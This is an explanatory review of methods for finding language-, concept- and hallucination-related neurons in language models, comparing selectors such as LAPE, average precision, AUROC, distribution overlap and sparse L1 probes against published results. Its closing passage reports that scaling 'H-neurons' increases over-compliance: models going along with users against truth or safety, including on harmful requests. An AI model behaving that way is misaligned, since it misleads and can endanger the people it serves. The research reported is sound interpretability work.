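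Raising the neurons to their average barely helped, and it ruined the Chinese answers on XQuAD. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also carry information the task needs, which a fixed value overwrites. They also conclude that zeroing the neurons doesn't degrade task performance much, even though it raises perplexity. Their XNLI results support this, but zeroing LAPE neurons lowered XQuAD scores by a fifth to two fifths in Llama 3.1, and by more in Mistral Nemo for Vietnamese and Chinese.

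Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues report better results, with gains of up to 10–20% on some tasks, which they attribute partly to adding activations instead of replacing them. However, they tested models that had not been trained on the task. Before any intervention, their Llama 3.1 scored 28.9% on XNLI in Hindi and 13.0% in Urdu. Guessing among the three options would give 33%, so the model must often have failed to produce a valid answer. Hindi and Urdu scores also improved when the team raised the neurons of almost any language, which suggests that the intervention partly fixed the form of the answers. The models that Mondal and colleagues trained did not have this problem, so they had less to gain.

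Rahmanisa and colleagues also found small effects when they raised the neurons of the language a task was in. Average accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and the task, though some individual languages gained much more. Raising another language's neurons lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points on two commonsense reasoning tasks and had smaller, mixed effects on a test of factual knowledge.

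### Training only the selected neurons

Mondal and colleagues also trained the neurons with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. In the feed-forward layers, they restricted these additions to language neurons. The training data was again the English version of the task. Vietnamese accuracy on XNLI was 80.1% to 80.2%, compared with 80.5% without this training, and Hindi and Urdu hardly changed either. Training randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

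Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues had more success with twelve languages that have little training data. For each language, they trained only the weights of its LAPE neurons, between 0.2% and 1% of the model's parameters, on up to 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the twelve languages. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other scores are accuracies.

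| Test | Before training | Random neurons | LAPE neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English (FLORES) | 11.6 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| Translation into English (FLORES) | 28.8 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 66.5 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 40.9 | 34.1 | 44.9 |
| General ability, average of six tests | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |

On one translation test, training random neurons worked almost as well as training LAPE neurons, and on a second it worked slightly better in one translation direction. LAPE's advantage was mostly on the other tests, where training random neurons made the model worse. The choice of neurons therefore seems to matter less for learning the language than for preserving the model's existing abilities.

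This makes sense if LAPE neurons are mostly inactive outside a few languages, because changing them would then rarely affect other work. Another possible explanation is that training upper layers does less harm. Most LAPE neurons are in the upper layers, while Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues spread the random neurons evenly over all layers. A control group of random neurons from the same layers as the LAPE neurons would separate the two explanations.

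Training only the LAPE neurons also beat training the full model by a wide margin, but this comparison is less informative because full training evidently broke the model. It lowered Belebele accuracy to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The positive and negative results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Mondal and colleagues tested whether English task data could improve a model's performance in another language through that language's neurons, without any new text in the language. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues supplied a large amount of text in the target language. They also trained the neurons' own weights and kept the attention layers fixed, whereas Mondal and colleagues trained attention in every condition. In Mondal and colleagues' experiments, the attention layers may have learned the task by themselves, leaving little for the language neurons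 to add.

*Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) suggests that choosing neurons with LAPE may matter little even when the training text is in the target language. Hsieh and Lian trained nine models to translate Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, using 24,526 pairs of Yami and Chinese texts. In the most direct comparison, LoRA training restricted to LAPE neurons scored 0.29 BLEU higher than training restricted to the same number of random neurons, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24. Unrestricted LoRA did better than both. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest advantage for LAPE, and Hsieh and Lian also trained attention in every condition. Still, their result is consistent with the small difference that Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues found on translation. The main argument for training LAPE neurons is that it preserves a model's other abilities, which the Yami study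 didn't measure.

### Control over a language and competence in it

Raising the activations of a few thousand neurons can make a model answer in Indonesian, so these neurons influence which language the model uses. The vocabulary and grammar may come from elsewhere in the model. The neurons could work like the language setting on a phone, which changes every menu but doesn't contain the translations.

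A translation experiment by Rahmanisa and colleagues helps to separate the two possibilities. They asked models to translate from English using two kinds of prompt, one that named the target language and one that only said to translate "into the target language". The scores below are BLEU scores for Indonesian from SeaLLMs-v3 7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages.

| Prompt | Unmodified | Indonesian neurons raised |
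|---|---|---|
| Doesn't name the language | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| Names Indonesian | 30.0 | 30.6 |

When the prompt left out the target language, raising the neurons let the model translate almost as well as it could with a clear instruction, but it added almost nothing when the prompt named Indonesian. Across all the models and languages tested with prompts that named the target language, raising the neurons lowered the score in about two thirds of cases. The neurons helped the model use an ability it already had, and they made no real difference for Quechua, which SeaLLMs-v3 7B could hardly translate into with either prompt.

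The quality scores from Tang and colleagues' steering experiment also suggest that models prefer English by default, not that they lack ability in other languages. The share of Indonesian questions answered in the correct language rose from 40% to 99%, but GPT-4's score for the content rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. For Vietnamese, the content score fell slightly, from 3.70 to 3.57. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who steer learned features instead of LAPE neurons, also treat English as a default preference.

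Raising a model's LAPE neurons can also fail to bring out an ability it has. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways of making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in 32 languages, with a score from 0 to 100 that combines use of the right language with relevance to the question. LAPE averaged 80.1, against 67.7 for an English instruction to answer in the target language. But LAPE scored only 27.4 for Georgian and 20.8 for Maltese. The instruction scored 80.3 and 68.7 for those languages, so the model could answer in both.

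Disabling French neurons makes the model predict French text less well, but this doesn't show that the neurons hold its competence in French, since they might only control which language it produces. Suppose that ablation moves half of the probability from French words to English ones, while the model's relative preferences among the French words stay the same. Each correct French word then has half its former probability, so perplexity on French text doubles, although the model's knowledge of French is intact.

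A better test is a task that requires the model to understand a language without writing it. XNLI comes close, because the answer is one of three labels. When Mondal and colleagues set LAPE neurons to zero, XNLI accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points in the languages they tested. XQuAD scores, which depend on reproducing text in the target language, fell sharply. This suggests that the neurons matter more for producing a language than for understanding it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the two tasks also differ in difficulty, and other neurons may have made up for the zeroed ones on XNLI.

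## Selectors that use the size and spread of activations

LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero, while other selectors also use its size. The older ones rank texts by activation and check whether the French texts come first. A method from September 2026 compares a neuron's whole range of activations in each language.

### Average precision

Suppose a neuron has the following average activations on six texts, two of which are French. The values are invented.

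| Rank | Language | Activation | French texts so far | Precision at each French text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French | 2.1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Spanish | 1.6 | 1 | |
| 3 | French | 1.4 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | Spanish | 0.5 | 2 | |
| 5 | Japanese | 0.3 | 2 | |
| 6 | Japanese | 0.2 | 2 | |

Precision at a given rank is the share of French texts among the texts down to that rank. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where a French text appears, which here is (1.00 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. It would be 1 if the two French texts came first and 0.27 if they came last. Average precision depends only on the order of the activations, so it doesn't matter that all six are positive.

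Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff introduced this way of choosing neurons in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020). They treated every unit in a model as a classifier for a concept and scored it by average precision. Their units included outputs of the attention layers, which brought the total for GPT-2 Large to 414,720. They collected sentences for 1,641 concepts, most of them senses of a word, such as "chair" as a piece of furniture. For 297 of these, a unit had to distinguish two senses of the same word, such as a seat and a professorship. In RoBERTa-L, the best unit scored above 0.90 for most of the simple senses, but many of the two-sense concepts had no unit above that score.

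Suau and colleagues tested whether the top units influence what a model writes by fixing them at a value typical of text containing the concept and having GPT-2 Large continue the phrase "Once upon a time". With 40 "bird" units fixed, the continuation didn't mention birds. With 60, it mentioned house sparrows, and with 200, it mostly repeated the word "bird". These are single examples, so they don't show how reliably the method works.

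The result also depends on how a researcher reduces a unit's activations on a text to one number. Suau and colleagues took the unit's highest activation on any token of the sentence. This can pick up a neuron like neuron I in the LAPE example, which fires on 5% of French tokens and never on other languages. If its firings were independent, it would fire at least once in about 64% of 20-token French sentences. Kojima and colleagues took the average over all tokens because they wanted neurons that respond throughout a text in a language.

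### Neurons at the bottom of the ranking

Kojima and colleagues used 500 texts in each of six languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They kept the top and bottom 1,000 neurons for each language, and most of these were in the first and last few layers. The bottom neurons tend to have their lowest activations on that language.

They then fixed these neurons at their median value on the target language and had each model generate 100 texts without a prompt. The table shows how many of the texts were in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

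| Model | No change | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

Fixing both groups changes twice as many neurons, which may explain part of the gain. The number of neurons can't explain the result for Chinese in BLOOM, where fixing the top neurons produced Chinese in 1% of texts, compared with 89% for the bottom neurons. A selector that keeps only neurons with high activations on a language would have missed the bottom neurons.

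The translation results resemble those for LAPE neurons. Kojima and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 7B to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming one. Fixing the activations of the German neurons raised the share of German answers from 0% to 66% and the BLEU score from 2.6 to 17.7. When the prompt named German, the same change lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. Fixing neurons can also override an instruction. With the Chinese neurons fixed, the model answered in Chinese 96% of the time when asked for Japanese. The method did little to improve translation in the smaller XGLM model, which tended to write the word "Deutsch" instead of a German translation when its German neurons were fixed.

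### Neurons for psychological concepts

Harada and Hamada (2026) applied average precision to personality traits in *Psychological Concept Neurons*. They used the 60 statements from a standard questionnaire for the "Big Five" traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. For each trait, they ranked the statements by a neuron's value before the activation function on the last token, and checked whether the statements about that trait came first.

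They tested the neurons in Llama 3 8B Instruct by raising those for one trait to a very high value and lowering those for the statement's true trait to a very low one. They measured the effect in two ways:

- **Reading the trait from the model's internal state.** A linear classifier, trained on the residual stream at layer 16, guessed which trait a statement was about. Changing the top 30% of neurons in that layer moved its guess to the chosen trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, and rarely to any other trait.
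- **The model's own answer.** The model had to name the trait in one word. Changing the top 30% of neurons in all layers moved the answer to the chosen trait at most about half of the time. The answer often moved to a trait that Harada and Hamada had not chosen, especially extraversion. Changing layer 16 alone had almost no effect.

The classifier's response isn't surprising, because the changed neurons write directly into the state it reads. The weaker effect on the answer suggests that later layers compensate or use other information. A cut at 30% is very loose, and with only 60 statements it probably admits many neurons that separate the traits hardly better than chance. Harada and Hamada used the same statements to select and test the neurons, so the success rates may not hold for new statements. The experiment concerned recognising which trait a sentence describes, and didn't test whether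 the model itself writes in a more extraverted way.

### The share of positive examples

Average precision has no fixed chance level. If we replace each Spanish and Japanese text in the earlier example with ten copies of itself, the second French text falls from rank 3 to rank 12, and average precision drops from 0.83 to 0.58, although the neuron hasn't changed.

Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, note that random guessing scores the share of positive examples. They also derived the lowest possible score, which occurs when all P positive examples rank below all N negative ones:

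minimum average precision = (1/P) × Σ i / (i + N), for i from 1 to P

One example in six is positive in the data of Kojima and colleagues, so a neuron that ranks examples at random scores about 0.17, and the lowest possible score is about 0.09. The neurons at the bottom of their ranking therefore lie in a narrow band, while those at the top can score anything up to 1. A researcher could put the two groups on the same scale by reversing the sign of each activation and computing the score again.

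A fixed threshold is hard to interpret for the same reason. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, selected neurons for everyday concepts such as "cat" from 400 sentences with the concept and 1,000 without it. They classed neurons scoring above 0.5 as positively associated with the concept and those scoring below 0.5 as negatively associated. But chance level was about 0.29 in their data, so a neuron scoring 0.4 would be classed as negatively associated even though it ranked the concept's sentences better than chance.

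They also found that selections from different samples agreed less at high thresholds with 2,000 negative sentences than with 1,000. They suggest that a larger negative set contains more sentences related to the concept, or activates more neurons with several meanings. Extra negatives also lower average precision scores, which makes the same threshold stricter and may contribute to the lower agreement.

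### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen French text gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen text in another language. The six texts in the example give eight pairs, and the French text has the higher activation in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. Adding ten copies of every non-French text doesn't change it. Chance is always 0.5, and a neuron that activates less on every French text than on any other text scores 0.

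In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) switched from average precision to AUROC because of its fixed chance level. They looked for neurons that separate 500 toxic sentences from 2,000 harmless ones. In the model MPT-7B, zeroing the neurons ranked highest by either measure gave a similar trade-off between lower toxicity and higher perplexity.

Average precision and AUROC can disagree about neurons that respond to only part of a concept. Suppose one text in six is French, and a neuron is strongly active on a quarter of the French texts but its activation doesn't distinguish the other French texts from non-French ones. Its average precision is about 0.44, well above the chance level of 0.17, but its AUROC is only 0.63. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so it favours neurons that respond rarely but almost exclusively to a concept. AUROC weights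 all pairs of French and non-French texts equally, so it favours neurons whose activation shifts a little on every French text.

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues also used a fixed chance level, so they didn't have to choose a number of neurons. They multiplied the output of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by 2 × (1 − AUROC), which halves the output at an AUROC of 0.75 and reduces it to zero at an AUROC of 1. In Mistral 7B, this cut a toxicity score from 0.380 to 0.173 and raised perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96. Zeroing a carefully chosen number of top neurons lowered that model's toxicity score further, to 0.103. In Falcon 7B, however, zeroing only lowered the score from 0.382 to 0.346, while the gradual method lowered it to 0.180. The success of an ablation therefore depends on how researchers change the neurons as well as which ones they select.

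### The standardised mean difference

Rank measures ignore how far apart the activations are. The standardised mean difference takes this into account by comparing the gap between two averages with the ordinary variation around them:

d = (mean on French − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

In the six-text example, the averages are 1.75 and 0.65 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.61, so d is 1.8. The share of French texts doesn't systematically change d when both groups vary equally, but extreme values affect it. If the highest French activation were 21 instead of 2.1, d would fall to 1.5, because the standard deviation would grow by a larger factor than the difference between the averages. Average precision and AUROC would stay the same.

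*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses ratios of this kind to predict when a steering vector will work. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Simple measures of the separation between the two sets of examples correlated consistently with steering success across model families. But steering vectors combine many units, so this doesn't show that d works well for selecting single neurons.

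Both d and AUROC can miss a difference in spread. Suppose a neuron's activation is −2 or 2 on French tokens and −0.2 or 0.2 on English ones, with each value equally likely within its language. Both averages are zero, so d is 0. The AUROC is 0.5, and the neuron fires on half the tokens in each language. Yet a single activation is enough to tell the languages apart. With equal numbers of tokens, average precision for French would be about 0.71, because half of the French values rank first and the other half last. If a researcher averaged over the tokens of each text first, this signal would disappear too.

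### Comparing whole distributions

The method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* can detect such differences. It starts with 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages, the same ones that Tang and colleagues used. For every neuron and language, it divides the range of gate activations, including negative ones, into 400 bins and records the share of tokens in each.

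To compare two languages, it calculates the overlap coefficient, which is the area that the two distributions share:

overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min( p_k(v), p_k′(v) ) dv

Here p_k(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. With a histogram, we take the smaller of the two shares in each bin and add them up. The following example uses an invented neuron and only four bins.

| Gate activation | English | French | Smaller share |
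|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −0.2 to 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| above 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The overlap is 0.40. It would be 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common.

The method then divides the languages into two groups. For every possible split, it finds the highest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other, and it chooses the split with the lowest such value. Suppose the English distribution overlaps with the French by 0.40, the Spanish by 0.35 and the Japanese by 0.30, and those three overlap with one another by 0.70 to 0.85. Separating English from the rest gives a highest overlap of 0.40. Any other split separates at least two of those three languages, so its highest overlap is at least 0.70. The method therefore puts English in its own group.

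It keeps the neuron if this value is at or below a threshold, and assigns it to the smaller group of languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold was 0.40, taken from the lowest 1% of overlap values. Of the model's 458,752 neurons, 2,972 passed as single-language neurons and 654 as multi-language neurons (two or three languages in the smaller group). A percentile cutoff always selects some neurons, as LAPE's 1% cut does, but here the threshold is also a measure of how specific they are.

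The exact measure of overlap makes little difference, as three other measures bounded in the same way selected nearly the same neurons. But Wasserstein distance and energy distance, which grow with the size of the activations, selected many neurons that the bounded measures did not. They tended to select neurons with large variance, and their selections were less specific.

### How much damage the selected neurons cause

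The study tested the neurons by replacing their activations with the mean and by setting them to zero. The table shows the on-target damage in Llama 3.1 8B, measured as the rise in average negative log-likelihood on held-out Wikipedia text. "New" refers to the single-language neurons selected by the distribution-aware method.

| Language | Neurons: LAPE | Neurons: new | Mean replacement: LAPE | Mean replacement: new | Zero: LAPE | Zero: new |
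|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004 | 1.466 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.332 | 0.009 | 0.280 | 0.006 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.141 | 1.208 | 0.121 | 0.297 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.075 | 1.843 | 0.066 | 0.165 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.918 | 1.662 | 0.406 | 0.881 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.239 | 0.419 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 2.169 | 1.596 | 1.724 | 0.834 |
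| Average | 655 | 425 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

With mean replacement, the new method's neurons caused about twice as much damage on average as LAPE's, although there were a third fewer of them. Damage per neuron, calculated for each language and then averaged, was 4.9 times as high as LAPE's, and 5.4 times as high on FLORES, a set of translated sentences. Off-target damage was only about 0.006. The advantage over LAPE also held in Llama 3.1 70B and Aya 23 8B.

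With zeroing, the average damage is slightly lower than LAPE's, and the same calculation gives an advantage per neuron of 2.4. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* argues that mean replacement is the natural test for neurons selected by differences between distributions. This is reasonable, and mean replacement didn't put LAPE's neurons at a disadvantage. But replacing a French neuron's value with its average on other languages also introduces a signal for those languages. The larger damage may come partly from this misleading signal rather than entirely from losing information about French.

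The damage extended to other tasks. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, mean replacement lowered Llama's accuracy in the target language by 4.9 points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE. On maths word problems, the drops were 9.4 and 7.0 points. Accuracy in other languages hardly changed. In this study the model chose each Belebele answer by the probability of its text, which is in the target language, so the test doesn't fully separate understanding a language from predicting its words.

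Zhang and colleagues' version of LAPE came closer to the new method's performance than LAPE did. When the methods selected equal numbers of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the new method's ratio of on-target to off-target damage was 4 to 8 times LAPE's, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times that of Zhang and colleagues' version.

### The Chinese-Japanese group

In the table, Chinese has only 27 single-language neurons and shows almost no damage. The method assigned another 376 neurons to groups that include Chinese, 232 of them to the pair Chinese and Japanese. Mean replacement of those 232 neurons raised negative log-likelihood by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. So the model does have neurons that matter for Chinese, but most of them also matter for Japanese.

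This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that LAPE's Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap. The same group was also the largest in Aya 23. The study attributes this to the characters the two languages share, although the experiments don't isolate this cause.

Other groups may reflect the training data more than the languages. In SmolLM3 3B, a small group of Indonesian-Vietnamese neurons caused substantial damage in both languages. The model officially supports neither language, and the study suggests that the model may depend on a few neurons for languages it handles poorly.

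### English neurons with negative activations

Most of the single-language neurons for English resemble neuron J in the LAPE example, which fires on several languages but rarely on French. In Llama 3.1 8B, 70% of them have a negative average activation on English text. All the English neurons together average 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. For each of the other six languages, at most 4% of the neurons have a negative average on their own language.

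The choice of ablation matters so much for English because these neurons are normally close to zero on English text. Setting them to zero therefore changes little, and the damage is 0.011. Replacing their values with their average on other languages switches them on, and the damage rises to 1.466. The model handles English worse when these neurons are active, so they seem to work more like a signal that the text is not in English. Describing them as neurons the model needs for English would be misleading.

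A steering experiment supports this reading. The researchers gave the model text in one language and tried to make it continue in another. They set the original language's neurons to their average activation on other languages, and the new language's neurons to their average activation on that language. The table shows, for each set of English neurons, the share of continuations in the intended language, averaged over six languages.

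| English neurons changed | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE (61 neurons) | 1% | 97% |
| New method, positive average on English (68 neurons) | 15% | 96% |
| New method, negative average on English | 75% | 71% |
| The 68 highest-ranked of the negative neurons | 76% | 43% |

The neurons that are active on English can move the model into English but are little use for moving it out. To move it out, 68 of the negative neurons are enough. LAPE misses the negative neurons for the same reason it misses neuron J. This pattern may explain why Gurgurov and colleagues had to set LAPE's English neurons below their natural range to drive Llama away from English. The effect varies between models, and in SmolLM3, using all the single-language neurons for English moved only 26% of texts out of English.

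### Moving random neurons equally far

The method selects neurons whose activations differ greatly between languages, so mean replacement changes those activations a lot. The damage could therefore result from any large change. To test this, the researchers chose the same number of random neurons from the same layers, excluding those that their method or LAPE had selected. They shifted each random neuron's activation by as many standard deviations as they had shifted those of the selected neurons, usually about two.

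Moving random neurons caused average damage of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. The damage was also 0.013 on the other languages, so there was no specific effect on the target language. Halving the distance reduced the damage to 0.006. The choice of neurons clearly matters, but the control is less informative about why, because it equalises the distance relative to each neuron's own variation. A neuron that normally varies little, or has a small writing vector, changes the residual stream less when it moves by two standard deviations. The changes to the selected neurons also probably add up to a consistent signal for another language, which the random changes don't.

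### Recording the gated product

The researchers also repeated the selection using the gated product instead of the gate activation. The table shows the ratio of on-target to off-target damage in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the seven languages.

| Selection uses | Mean replacement changes | LAPE | Zhang and colleagues | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate activation | gate activation | 22.8 | 126.0 | 273.7 |
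| product | gate activation | 4.5 | 13.3 | 193.9 |
| product | product | 3.9 | 9.9 | 97.2 |

LAPE loses most of its selectivity when it uses the product of the gate activation and the second branch, because this product is positive on about half of the tokens in every language. Suppose a neuron's gate activation is 2 on French and −0.2 on English, and its second branch is equally often 1 and −1. The product is then −2 or 2 on French and −0.2 or 0.2 on English, as in the earlier example. It is positive half of the time in both languages, so the neuron gets the maximum entropy. The overlap coefficient is still 0, because the two distributions have no values in common.

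The new method's ratio also falls, from 273.7 to 193.9 when only the selection changes, and to 97.2 when mean replacement changes the product as well. The product's average differs much less between languages than the gate activation's, so replacing one language's average with another's is a weaker intervention. In the invented example, both averages are zero.

### Limits of the distribution-aware method

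The experiments cover seven languages, and all the models have gated layers with the SiLU function, so it is unknown whether the method works as well in other models. Like LAPE's, its results also depend on which languages are compared. If researchers added Catalan, many French neurons might become French-Catalan neurons, or they might fail the threshold if Catalan lay between French and the other languages.

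The rule that a neuron belongs to the smaller group makes sense for seven languages, but not for two labels, such as hallucinated and correct answers. Each group then contains one label, so the method can rank neurons by overlap but can't assign them to a label. Researchers would have to assign them by comparing average activations or by intervening on the neurons.

The method also misses neurons that respond to only a few tokens. If a neuron fires on 5% of French tokens and otherwise behaves the same in every language, its French distribution overlaps with the others by about 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.40. Average precision computed on the highest activation in each sentence could still find such a neuron.

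## Selecting neurons with a trained classifier

The selectors described so far score each neuron on its own. Researchers can also train a classifier to predict the label from many neurons at once, then keep the neurons that training gave weight to. If training sets most of the weights to zero, the classifier is called a sparse probe. A prominent claim based on sparse probes is that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict hallucinated answers, which are fluent but false.

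### How a sparse probe selects neurons

Each training example is a text with a label, such as "French" or "not French", and one number per neuron, such as its average activation on the text. Logistic regression multiplies each neuron's number x_j by a weight w_j, adds up the results and turns the sum s into a probability:

s = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_D x_D

probability of French = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

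Here D is the number of neurons and b is a constant. Training adjusts b and the weights to give the correct labels high probabilities. But a model may have 350,000 neurons and a study only 2,000 examples, so a great many combinations of weights will fit the examples perfectly, and most of them would do badly on new texts. Training therefore also penalises large weights, usually in one of two ways:

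L1: minimise prediction error + λ × Σ |w_j|

L2: minimise prediction error + λ × Σ w_j²

The L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, while L2 only makes them smaller. Suppose λ is 1, and raising a neuron's weight from 0 to 0.01 would reduce the prediction error by 0.001. L1 adds a penalty of 0.01 for this change, which is larger than the reduction in error, so the weight stays at zero. The L2 penalty is only 0.0001, so the neuron gets a small weight.

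The selected neurons are those with non-zero weights, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them. A short list is therefore partly a result of the penalty, and doesn't show that the model itself uses only a few neurons.

Researchers can also fix the number of neurons a probe uses. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on between 1 and 256 neurons to detect over 100 properties of text. Single neurons identified French text well, but the search for a "falsehood" neuron failed. Probes with few neurons did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, and accuracy kept rising up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this large probe detected the model's confusion at an unexpected statement rather than falsehood.

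### Two nearly identical neurons

Suppose neurons K and M have the same activation on every text, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on this signal. Its predictions are the same however the weight is divided between K and M, so only the penalty determines the split.

| Weight on K | Weight on M | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

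The L2 penalty is lowest when the two neurons share the weight equally. The L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided, so the division depends on the details of the training procedure. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proved this for identical features and noted that L1 tends to select just one feature, arbitrarily, from a highly correlated group.

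Real neurons are never identical, but a tiny difference can determine which one L1 selects. If M's activations are 1% larger than K's on every text, M needs a weight of only 1.98, so L1 gives M all the weight and K none. A slightly different sample of texts might reverse the choice. A researcher who sees only the final list would conclude that M is a French neuron and K is not. Zou and Hastie's elastic net addresses this by combining the L1 and L2 penalties, so that correlated features tend to be selected or dropped as a group.

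### Scoring neurons together or separately

A selector that scores neurons separately, such as AUROC, gives neurons K and M the same score and keeps both or neither. It also misses neurons that are useful only in combination. Suppose one neuron responds to both French and formal writing, a second responds only to formal writing, and formal writing is equally common in all the languages. The second neuron alone can't be used to tell whether a text is French, but a classifier can subtract its activation from the first neuron's to get a cleaner signal, which gives the second neuron a negative weight. A neuron's weight therefore describes its role in the classifier, which may differ from its own response to the concept.

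A set of neurons that predicts a concept better doesn't necessarily have more effect on the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov compared rankings of coordinates in a multilingual BERT and found that ranking by the difference between class averages was usually worse for prediction than ranking by the weights of a linear classifier. They then shifted the top coordinates towards another grammatical value, such as from singular to plural, and counted how often the model predicted the same word in a different form. For grammatical number in Spanish, in the last layer, this happened 40% of the time with 80 coordinates chosen by the difference in averages, and 23% of the time with 150 chosen by the classifier.

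However, the test favours the simple ranking, because it shifts each coordinate in proportion to its difference in averages. Even so, the classifier did slightly better on English tense, and the two rankings were about equal in a second model, XLM-R.

### Neurons that predict hallucinated answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a sparse probe to look for neurons associated with hallucination. They asked each of six models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and sampled ten answers to each question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without ever declining to answer.

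GPT-4o then marked the tokens that stated the answer, such as a name, as opposed to filler like "The answer is". For each token, Gao and colleagues measured how large a neuron's contribution was relative to the output of its whole layer:

relative contribution = |z| × length of w_out / length of the layer's output

Here z is the neuron's gated product and w_out is its writing vector. A neuron with a high activation but a short writing vector scores low on this measure, known as CETT. The score doesn't depend on the sign of z, so it is the same whether the neuron adds or subtracts its writing vector. CETT measures only the size of the contribution, not whether it made the false answer more likely.

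Gao and colleagues averaged the measure separately over the answer tokens and over all other tokens, which gave two training examples per response. They labeled the answer tokens of hallucinated responses positive and the other three groups negative, to avoid selecting neurons that respond to any stated fact or to writing in general. They trained a classifier with an L1 penalty and called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

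They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The selection therefore partly favours neurons that can be suppressed without harming the model's answers.

For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They trained all the classifiers on TriviaQA. The table shows the percentage of responses each classifier labelled correctly. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last pair of columns is for questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine.

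| Model | TriviaQA: random | TriviaQA: H-neurons | BioASQ: random | BioASQ: H-neurons | Non-existent: random | Non-existent: H-neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 52.8 | 69.5 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.0 | 71.0 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
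| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 52.9 | 66.0 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 66.9 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

Classifiers that use H-neurons predict hallucination much better than those that use random neurons in almost every case. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, where the H-neuron classifier did worse than the random-neuron one on questions about non-existent things. The selections are tiny, with about nine of 458,752 neurons chosen in Llama 3.1 8B.

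Random neurons also score above the 50% expected from guessing on TriviaQA, so information about hallucination is spread widely through the models. The H-neurons score higher than random neurons, which shows that they are a good selection, but other selections could also be good.

### Scaling the neurons

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the model ran. They measured "over-compliance", a tendency to go along with the user at the expense of truth or safety. The tests covered questions with a false premise, misleading background text, users who doubt a correct answer, and harmful requests. Compliance generally increased with the factor, though some models' scores rose and fell.

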